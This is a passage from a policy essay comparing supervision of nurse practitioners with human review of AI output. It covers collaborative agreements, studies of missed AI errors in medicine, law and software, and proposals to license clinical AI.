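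Physicians also need a reason to do the reviews. Collip argued that the NP could enforce the agreement, but the court found it "ludicrous" to expect an NP to sue for more supervision. That leaves patients' lawsuits and the medical boards to enforce it. Insurance pays most malpractice damages, and premiums depend mainly on specialty and location, so a lawsuit costs a careless supervisor less than the amount of the verdict.

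Some boards are also reluctant to punish physicians. The consumer group Public Citizen ranks Georgia's board next to last in serious disciplinary actions against physicians (Teegardin, 2026, *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation*). The ranking covers all kinds of misconduct, not only supervision failures, and a low rank could also reflect better physicians. Still, a Georgia physician who skips a few chart reviews is probably unlikely to be disciplined.

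### Someone to call

Having a physician to call helps only if the practitioner asks. In *Careful Collaboration*, a malpractice insurer's guide, Freeden describes a PA who sent home a 23-year-old woman with a fever and abdominal pain. The PA didn't consult the supervising physician, who was in the same emergency department and co-signed the notes a few days later. Three days after the visit, the patient returned with a burst appendix. Experts who reviewed the case believed that a consultation would have led to an earlier diagnosis, though that is easier to say once the diagnosis is known.

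Most advanced practice nurses ask physicians for advice. In late 2017, Martin and Alexander (2019), in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, surveyed 8,701 of them in 29 states that required such agreements for at least some of these nurses. About 94% had discussed a patient with a member of their physician team in the past month. But only 50% spoke with their supervising physician in person at least once a month, and 62% were in touch by phone, text or email that often. Some of the advice probably came from physicians who had no legal duty to give it.

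Consultation is also common without a mandate. The emergency NPs in Chan and Chen's study had no legal supervisor but requested consults more often than physicians did. A hospital NP who loses a supervisor still has colleagues nearby to consult.

The mandate is more likely to matter for an NP who runs a rural clinic alone. In Georgia, the physician must be available for immediate consultation or name a substitute, according to the Georgia Composite Medical Board's *IV Hydration/Therapy Position Statement* (2026). If neither is available, the nurse may not do the delegated work. This rule could benefit the nurse's patients even if the physician never reads a chart.

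Several things could make the advice less useful, however. If the NP pays a flat monthly fee, each call takes the physician's time without earning the physician more money. An NP may also hesitate to admit doubts to someone who can end their right to practice. And the physician may know little about the problem. WABE's *Nurses warn that new interpretation of Georgia law will mean less care* (2026) reports that the director of Georgia's medical board told lawmakers about physicians who oversee care outside their specialty.

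To measure this benefit, researchers would need to compare how often isolated NPs get advice before and after a state drops the mandate. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think the mandate helps some NPs who work alone and does little for the rest.

### The price of a signature

In Martin and Alexander's survey, 20% of nurses said that they or their employer paid a collaborating physician. Only about 4% used their own money to maintain an agreement. These nurses paid a median of $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, and the most any of them paid was about $50,000 a year. Martin and Alexander, who work for the national association of nursing boards, emphasize these figures, but most nurses who need an agreement pay nothing themselves.

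A fee of $500 a month could pay for real supervision. Suppose an NP writes 400 charts a month. Reading 10% of them for five minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, which costs $500 at $150 an hour for the physician's time. That leaves nothing for phone calls or the risk of a lawsuit. The fee is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it is high for a physician who only signs.

The pattern of fees suggests that many nurses are paying for legal permission more than for supervision. After adjustment for other differences, fees were no more common among early-career nurses than among experienced ones, although beginners should need more of a physician's time. Fees were much more common when the physician worked elsewhere, reported by 35% of nurses whose physician was outside their city or town and 13% of those who shared an office with the physician. In private practices run by nurses,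 54% of nurses reported a fee.

Agreements can also end unexpectedly. About a third of the nurses had lost a supervising physician or needed to change one. Some took months to find a replacement, and a nurse whose state requires an agreement may be unable to practice in the meantime.

In May 2026, Georgia's medical board issued a position statement that tried to stop nurses from paying the physicians who supervise them. State law already barred physicians from being employees of the nurses they supervise, except in certain institutions. The board interpreted "employee" to include any physician the nurse pays for supervision. It applied the same interpretation to payments made through companies that match nurses with physicians, and named three such companies.

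The board's concern was reasonable, because a physician whose fee depends on a nurse's clinic has a reason not to criticize the nurse's work. The Medical Association of Georgia's lawyer told lawmakers that the target was "rubber-stamp relationships", which nurses could buy online for $500 or $1,000 a month. But few physicians will take on the work and legal risk without pay. "Nobody's going to consult for free," a clinic owner said in WSB-TV's *Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down* (2026). According to WABE, the director of the state's nursing board called payment the "foundation" of the agreements and said physicians were ending theirs or considering it. The medical association's chief executive said the guidance did not prohibit compensation, which is hard to reconcile with its text.

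Nurses protested outside the state Capitol, and the Georgia Composite Medical Board agreed to reconsider. Teegardin (2026) reports in *Nurses concerned about Georgia medical board's announcement on IV clinics* that the medical association's lawyer argued against withdrawing the statement entirely, because that would suggest the board backs down when it tries to enforce the law. In a letter dated June 4, the board said it was not terminating any active agreements and promised to look more closely at whether physicians and nurses really collaborate (Georgia Composite Medical Board, 2026).

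That will be difficult to judge from an application, which shows only what a physician has promised to do. The board had denied about 6.6% of the agreements submitted through its online system, according to AmSpa's *New Georgia Medical Board Statement on IV Therapy Statement* (2026). The low rate could mean that most arrangements are sound, or that sham ones look acceptable in their applications.

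States can also limit how many NPs each physician supervises. *Nurse practitioner oversight ratios and labor market outcomes* (Smith and Markowitz, 2025) found that abolishing these limits in New York, Nevada and Pennsylvania had little effect on the supply of NPs. In New York, it also had no clear effect on their wages or hours. The study compared each state with a weighted mix of other states, a method called synthetic control.

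The simplest explanation is that few physicians had reached the limit. If so, a limit does little harm but also has little benefit for most NPs, whose physicians already supervise only a few people. It could still stop the occasional physician from signing a dozen agreements, as Collip did. The result is not evidence that the supervision requirement itself is harmless, because NPs in a state without a limit may still need to find and pay a physician.

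### Patient safety and competition

Medical associations defend supervision mainly as a safety measure. They argue that a physician should remain involved when an NP diagnoses or prescribes because NPs have less training. The head of Georgia's association added that a physician who works for the nurse can't exercise independent judgment. These arguments are plausible, and Chan and Chen's results suggest that the difference in training matters in emergency departments.

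Many economists object that the rules restrict competition. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, made this case in a 2014 policy paper on advanced practice nurses. An NP who wants to open a clinic must get a signature from a member of a competing profession, who can refuse or charge for it. Fewer clinics open, and those that do may pass the fee on to patients. Two findings are consistent with this argument. Well-child exams had higher prices in states that restricted NPs' prescribing, and Currie and colleagues found that physicians prescribed more opioids once NPs could compete with them.

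Physicians can be right about training and still benefit from having fewer competitors. Individual supervisors may lose out, since they take on legal risk, often for little or no pay, while other physicians in the area benefit. The associations' financial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for good evidence.

The safety argument depends on what the physician does. If the physician reads charts and answers calls, patients may get some protection in return for higher prices and fewer clinics. If the physician only signs, patients get very little protection but still face both problems, because a nurse practitioner can't open a clinic without the signature.

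## How well do people check AI output that they must approve?

When researchers plant errors in AI output, professionals usually let at least a third of them through, and sometimes well over half. People do much better when finding errors is their only task. Review can also make output worse, because reviewers reject some of the AI's correct answers.

### Errors in drafts and diagnoses

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A clinician edits each draft and sends it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care physicians, who each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only five physicians caught the error in a draft that treated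 a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the errors in AI-generated drafts, and only one caught all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

The batch contained only 18 messages, and 22% of the drafts were wrong. Errors are probably rarer in a real inbox and therefore easier to miss. But a physician who knows the patient might notice errors that a stranger wouldn't. It is also unclear how many of the misses the AI caused, because the physicians did not write any replies without a draft. One error was outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, which a physician who didn't know the current guidance could have given without the AI.

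*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

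The physicians with unaltered advice named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The second group's advice was flawed in only three of the six cases, so the drop in accuracy in those three was probably about twice the overall gap. If the second group was also right in 90.5% of the other three cases, it must have been right in only about 62% of the flawed ones to average 76.1%.

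These physicians had training, plenty of time and permission to ignore the AI, so people without these advantages may do worse. The trial compared wrong advice with mostly right advice, so some of the gap could come from losing good advice rather than from being misled. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy to well below what people achieved without AI.

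*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 answers from 46 physicians and recorded what they would have answered alone. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without AI to 82.6% with it. But when a physician had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the physician abandoned the right answer about 35% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many AI errors a physician would stop. The physician has to know the right answer and also stick to it. If physicians know the answer 70.8% of the time and keep it 64.6% of the time when the AI disagrees, they stop

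0.708 × 0.646 ≈ 46%

of the AI's errors. The true share is probably lower, because questions that the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for physicians too. By this estimate, the 50% detection rate assumed earlier for chart review would be slightly optimistic for AI answers, even with a small number of questions.

*EduPanel* (2026), an experiment in education, produced a similar figure. Experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained a planted error, and caught 44% of the errors. They caught 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of false negatives, where it missed something that was.

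Omissions are hard to catch in other fields too. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why this is so in legal drafting. A lawyer can look up an invented case, but nothing in a brief points to the binding precedent it leaves out. The lawyer has to redo the research the AI was supposed to do to find the missing precedent.

### What makes people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output that one would have rejected using one's own judgment alone. Physicians in the trial above showed this bias when they gave up right answers. The errors that physicians missed in Biro and colleagues' simulation count as automation bias only if the physicians would have handled the messages correctly without a draft.

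Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

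The two groups had almost the same accuracy when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would therefore think the beginners were just as good at the job. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, since a product whose suggestions were wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust.

A person's background can also affect how they respond to AI advice outside medicine. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw AI advice, and could then change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice in 9% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The cadets' advantage could come from their training or from the kind of person who becomes a cadet. They had no such advantage with good advice, which they remained reluctant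 to follow.

People in that experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias. This seems to help less than one might hope, because the 46 physicians' unaided answers were also recorded, yet they abandoned about a third of the correct ones that the AI contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources.

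It is still sensible for reviewers to form a view before seeing the AI's output, since otherwise they have nothing to compare it with. But this takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI. An employer who bought a diagnostic AI to save time, for example, is unlikely to accept that physicians must diagnose every case before seeing the AI's diagnosis.

How a program displays its answers can make automation bias worse. Among the 46 physicians, those who had the wrong answer adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it lacked a supporting citation and 77% when it had one. But those who had the right answer resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it lacked a citation and only 35% when it had one. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but a drop this large is hard to explain without the citations. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarized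 in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't prevent this.

Citations had better results in a court setting. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. An AI assistant checked each case against the legal requirements and cited the relevant documents. For requirements that took a lot of searching, the assistant reduced students' errors by up to 62% and their review time by up to 34%. These figures are for the requirements where the assistant helped most, and the students had more time and resources than court staff do.

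This doesn't contradict the medical results, because the 46 physicians also did better overall with AI. A citation is probably also more useful in this kind of review than in medicine. A reader checking whether a document is in the file can open the file and look. In medicine, a citation can lead to a real paper that supports the answer in general, even though the answer is wrong for a particular patient.

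The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favorably. Rejecting an output at sign-off often takes extra effort too, because the reviewer has to write a reason or redo the work, whereas approving usually takes one click.

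Time pressure probably has a similar effect, but the evidence is less direct. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, 41% said they felt pressure to review code faster at least half the time. The survey links AI-written code to shallower reviews, but it can't show how many more errors developers missed as a result.

### When reviewers reject good output

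A reviewer can also overrule an AI that was right. When the 46 physicians had a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they failed to adopt the AI's answer 36% of the time. In *EduPanel*, the experts rejected 10% of the correct ratings.

Rejecting 10% of correct outputs matters a great deal when most of the output is correct. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 2% are wrong. A reviewer with the *EduPanel* experts' detection rate catches about 9 of the 20 errors and also rejects 98 of the 980 correct outputs. If the reviewer replaces everything rejected with their own work, and a tenth of that work is wrong, the review fixes about eight errors and introduces about ten.

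More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *e* the share of replacements that are wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *d* × (1 − *e*) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *e*.

With *d* at 44%, *f* at 10% and *e* at 10%, this holds only if more than about 2.5% of the AI's outputs are wrong. The 10% for *e* is an assumption, and a reviewer who looks up the answer before rejecting anything would do better. Rejections also matter less when they only cause a delay. But the formula shows that as an AI improves, a review that once reduced errors can start to add them, unless the reviewers also get better at recognizing correct output.

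Everett and colleagues did not find that physicians working with AI reliably outperformed the AI alone at diagnosis. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. Both trials used written cases, so they don't measure how well an AI would do in a clinic without someone to examine the patient and decide which facts to give it.

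Reviewers can also be more skeptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who gave the second opinion on mammograms. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI instead of a person. But the radiologists also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found, and their skepticism didn't fully make up for the AI's weaker first readings. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a human, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

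### When checking is the whole job

People can be good at finding errors when that is all they have to do. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists searched 200 radiology reports for planted errors such as spelling mistakes, omissions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89% of the errors and less senior doctors found 80%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report.

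The radiologists did much better than the physicians did with patient messages, and may have spent less time per item. They knew they were looking for errors, and many of the errors were visible in the text. The result supports quick checks for mistakes of that kind, but it is little evidence of how well reviewers would catch a report that is well written and internally consistent but describes the scan incorrectly. GPT-4 found 83% of the same errors in 3.5 seconds per report, so reviewers may add little for errors that software can also find.

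Careful editing also works, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which comes to an hour and a half a day for a clinician who sees 20 patients. Editing can still be faster than writing the notes from scratch, but a clinician who approves a day's notes in ten minutes is not reviewing them this carefully.

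In daily practice, clinicians are selective about which AI drafts they send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used record-system logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024, and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, which gave the staff more to read.

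*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies. Physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and wrote longer replies. Some kept the pleasantries from the drafts but substantively edited the rest. This makes Biro and colleagues' simulation look somewhat pessimistic, because physicians in a real clinic can ignore a draft and write their own reply. But neither study of daily practice counted the errors in the replies physicians sent.

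### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Insurance, law and software all have cases in which a professional's approval was supposed to catch errors in a program's output. In all three fields, approving the output takes far less time than checking it. The cases can't show how many errors the approvals stopped, because a wrong denial that a doctor overturned, or an invented citation that a lawyer deleted before filing, rarely becomes public.

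In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match under Cigna's rules, a doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) summarizes the report and the lawsuits that followed.

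Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, equivalent to about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna therefore could not have given every claim a substantive review without changing the whole system.

Cigna calls the report misleading. It says PxDx is a simple process for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and does not use AI or an algorithm. It also says the review happens only after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care, and that most patients have no extra costs even if Cigna denies the claim.

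These are reasonable points about how much harm the denials did. If Cigna's rules were nearly always right, careful review would have changed few decisions. But a doctor can't identify the exceptions in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors who signed the denials reviewed them in name only, however good the rules were.

A federal judge in California made a similar point on March 31, 2025. Cigna's plans require a medical director to decide whether care is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also rejected some of the patients' other claims, partly because Cigna had evidence that PxDx had not denied care to three of the patients who sued.

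The case has not reached trial, which the existing schedule sets for November 30, 2027. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, both sides report that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. These could eventually show how often doctors disagreed with the program, which would be far better evidence of how well they checked its output than the average time per case. Both sides proposed that the patients ask the court by October 29 to let them sue on behalf of a larger group, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. A second lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

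### Invented citations in court

A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally answerable for it. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The case got worldwide attention, but other lawyers later made the same mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

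Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves, as Hicks notes. They have no license to lose and may not know how to look up a case, so the total greatly overstates how often lawyers fail to check. But many of the cases do involve lawyers, and some of the penalties are severe. Charlotin lists an Alabama Supreme Court case from April 2026 in which a lawyer faced $17,200 in costs, a filing ban and a referral to the bar. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The database also includes a case in Québec in which a court annulled an arbitrator's decision because the decision relied on sources that didn't exist.

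An invented citation is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because looking up a case in a legal database usually takes a minute or two. A lawyer who files one probably didn't look it up. Such filings are good evidence that some professionals sign without checking, even when they risk their own money and reputation.

The cases in the database are poor evidence of how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many invented citations they removed before filing, or how many judges also missed. If lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in this period, 1,000 failures would be a rate of one in a thousand. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

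The number of cases has also started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers less than two months, and he may not have found all recent cases yet. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the number fell mainly because lawyers had fewer invented cases to miss, not because their signatures became more reliable.

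In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and report that the number was growing from year to year, despite predictions that sanctions would deter people. This is compatible with Charlotin's figures, in which the four quarterly counts for 2026 total 1,390, compared with about 940 for all earlier years combined. 2026 was therefore the worst year so far, even though the counts fell during the year. But lawyers' use of AI was also growing, so sanctions may have made each lawyer more careful even as the total rose.

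Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and in the best result they highlight, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. It scored 55% on a measure that also penalizes false alarms, which implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. A lawyer would have to look up about five flagged citations to find two errors, which is a reasonable amount of work for a single brief. Newer models are probably more accurate.

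### Senior engineers and AI-written code

Software teams commonly require a second engineer to approve a change before it takes effect. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon had begun requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

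Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* also reports extra approvals for critical systems. Amazon may have tightened approval for all changes to critical systems, including AI-assisted ones, without a separate rule for AI.

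Amazon says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer reviewing the change might have caught the mistake, but only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or checking the advice independently.

Developers elsewhere report similar difficulties. In *Level Up!*, 27% said that code they reviewed was subtly incorrect at least half the time. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but would have broken the way people view their mail in nearly all cases, which the team noticed only after the code was merged. The paper also found that 15% said changes they wanted to review went ahead without their review at least half the time. These are developers' impressions, and people remember bugs that got through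 better than the many changes that worked.

The most direct evidence on whether more bugs get through is fairly reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its engineers to double their output. Bug fixes within seven days, a possible sign that reviewers had approved defective code, were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written changes than after other changes. But new features were also 4.8 points more common, which suggests that engineers who used AI were making more changes of every kind. The difference between the two figures was far from statistically significant.

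This is some evidence against a large increase in defects, but the study could not distinguish fixes to the AI-written changes from fixes to something else in the same code. About 45% of all changes also had a follow-up fix within a week, so a modest number of extra bugs would be hard to see. If the number of defects did stay the same, the reviewers may have caught the AI's mistakes, or the AI may have made no more mistakes than the engineers did.

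## Does the comparison between supervised clinicians and AI hold?

Several health-policy researchers want to regulate medical AI much as states regulate nurse practitioners (NPs). The comparison holds fairly well for supervisors, because the same physicians would supervise AI with the same limited time. But it is a poor guide to how safe lightly supervised AI would be, because NPs have shown in training and practice that they can do most of their work alone, and a new AI system may not have shown this.

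### Three levels of oversight

*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) adapts three states' rules for nurse practitioners to AI that diagnoses or treats patients without a clinician's input. The states are Massachusetts (full practice), Arkansas (reduced practice) and Florida (restricted practice), and each one's rules become a set of rules for AI. Under this proposal, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would assign each product to one of three levels.

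Products at the least strict level would work alone, within the uses and patient groups the FDA had cleared. At the middle level, physicians at the clinic would write a "collaborative protocol" that sets which functions to switch on and how much to review. For an AI that prescribes antibiotics for ear infections, the protocol might require the physician to review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. Under a "supervisory protocol", the strictest level, a physician would review every diagnosis, treatment and prescription before it took effect.

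Morrell and colleagues would set the level of supervision according to the risk to patients, the quality of the evidence, and whether the developer had trained and tested the product on similar patients. For example, products for critical conditions could always need a supervisory protocol.

Morrell and colleagues want physicians involved partly because regulators learn so little once a device is on sale. The FDA estimates that only 0.5% of medical device incidents get reported, and patients can't judge a diagnosis as well as a physician can. This is a good reason to have a clinician watch the results. But they are too optimistic in expecting review at the strictest level to ensure that every decision meets clinical standards, since professionals who approve AI output usually miss at least a third of planted errors.

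The middle level lets the people involved decide how much oversight there will be, so it could lead to protocols as empty as some of the Florida agreements in Ritter's survey. But Morrell and colleagues propose stronger enforcement than most NPs' supervisors face. Medicare could pay only for AI that follows its protocol, and physicians who billed for AI that didn't could be liable for defrauding the government.

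### A license for AI

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, go further and propose licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Shachar also co-wrote the earlier paper. Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner* that the FDA's rules for medical software assume a product that stays the same, has a narrow purpose and comes from one manufacturer. General-purpose models change often and do many tasks, and a product may combine parts from several companies.

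A summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the parallels with human licensing. The AI would take the equivalent of board exams, then complete what Bressman and colleagues call a residency, working under supervision in an accredited health system. Its license would list the functions it may perform, the patients it may treat and how independently it may work. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The developer would retest the AI every year using updated tests. A board could put the system on probation, require changes or revoke its license.

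The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would be liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performed with more autonomy. Developers should bear some of the liability because they are usually the only ones who can repair the model. But a physician who had to approve more higher-risk work than anyone could read would still be liable for it, which is the blame without control that Elish described.

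*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) proposes a better answer to this problem, which is to increase developers' liability as human review of the system becomes formal rather than meaningful. A physician's signature would not make the AI count as supervised if the physician had no time to read the output.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the licensing proposal a "clever thought experiment" in their accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They find the comparison apt in one respect, since generative models can make mistakes that resemble human gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgment. But they think some central regulation will probably still be needed to look for a model's specific dangers before anyone uses it. They also doubt that liability is settled, and ask whether a board could acquire the necessary expertise.

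### Who should issue it?

States license clinicians in the United States, but many people who want to license AI would prefer the federal government to do it. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes licensing AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that Congress should create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certification would bind the states. States would still control matters such as scope of practice, supervision and insurance coverage.

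Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. To work there, an AI would first have to match or beat the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The resulting license might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

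Others want states to take the lead. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, asserts that states have authority over the practice of medicine and that regulation must not protect clinicians' incomes. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). ALEC, an association of state legislators, has a closely related draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Under it, a company would normally hold a provisional license for two years, then get a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician. If the state did not decide on an application in time, usually within 90 days, the company would get a temporary license based on its own sworn statement. A state without enough staff to evaluate an AI system by the deadline would therefore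 have to let it start work without an evaluation.

The American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician. According to Nonalgorithmic, its October 2026 framework uses "licensure" to mean permission for a system to work in a defined clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine". A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe drugs only with the state's authorization and the FDA's approval, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

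State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

The case for a federal test of competence is stronger for AI than for nurse practitioners. Each state licenses different nurses, but the same model could be used in all fifty, and testing it fifty times would be wasteful. But passing a national test would not show that the model works in a particular hospital. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely sold program for detecting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that good results reported by the vendor don't guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients.

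### Exams, discipline and correction

A nurse practitioner has a degree, has passed an exam and can lose a license. Each of these safeguards would do less to make an AI safe than it does to make a human clinician safe.

A person who passes a nursing exam has also spent years around patients, so the exam doesn't need to test whether they would notice that someone has stopped breathing. An AI with the same score may lack these untested abilities. Its score is therefore weaker evidence that it can work alone, and supervisors have to learn more about its abilities during the supervised period.

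An NP who fears losing a license has a reason to examine each patient properly. Revoking an AI's license punishes the company that runs it. That could still work, because the company decides how much to spend on testing, and one fix can benefit every later patient. But the penalty has to be large compared with the company's revenue. The ALEC draft would instead allow limits on damages for harms such as pain and suffering during the provisional period.

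NPs also remember being corrected. If a physician tells an NP that a dose was too high, the NP will probably prescribe less next time. An AI may repeat the mistake unless someone changes the model or its instructions. Comments on individual charts are therefore a poor way to improve an AI unless they reach someone who can make those changes. But a developer can correct every copy at once, while a physician has to teach each NP separately.

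### Asking for help

Much of the protection a supervisor gives an NP's patients depends on the NP knowing when to call. People sometimes misjudge this, as did the PA who sent home a patient with appendicitis without consulting the physician in the same department. But an NP who feels unsure can call even if no one planned for that particular case.

For an AI, the developer has to design the conditions for referring a case to a clinician and then measure how well they work. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases, gets 200 of them wrong and refers 500 to a physician. If 120 of the errors are among those 500, almost one in four of the cases the physician reviews will contain an error, and the physician will be less likely to miss errors than if they were rare. If the referrals are unrelated to the errors, the 500 cases will contain only about ten errors, as a random sample would.

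A developer can run this test before the AI sees any patients and adjust how readily it refers cases. Nobody can do that as precisely with an NP, so this difference favors AI if the developer has done both. Without the test, a supervisor who waits for the AI to refer hard cases doesn't know how many it fails to refer. The ALEC draft sensibly treats a failure to refer a patient as an adverse event if it causes serious harm or a serious risk of it.

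Fluent writing makes errors harder to spot in cases that aren't referred to the physician. A hesitant note from a nurse practitioner can prompt the physician to look more closely, but an AI may describe a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* cites this fluency as a reason clinicians may struggle to verify what AI has written.

### One fault, many patients

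Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to licensing AI agents as if they were clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), one of his reasons is that an agent can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician can.
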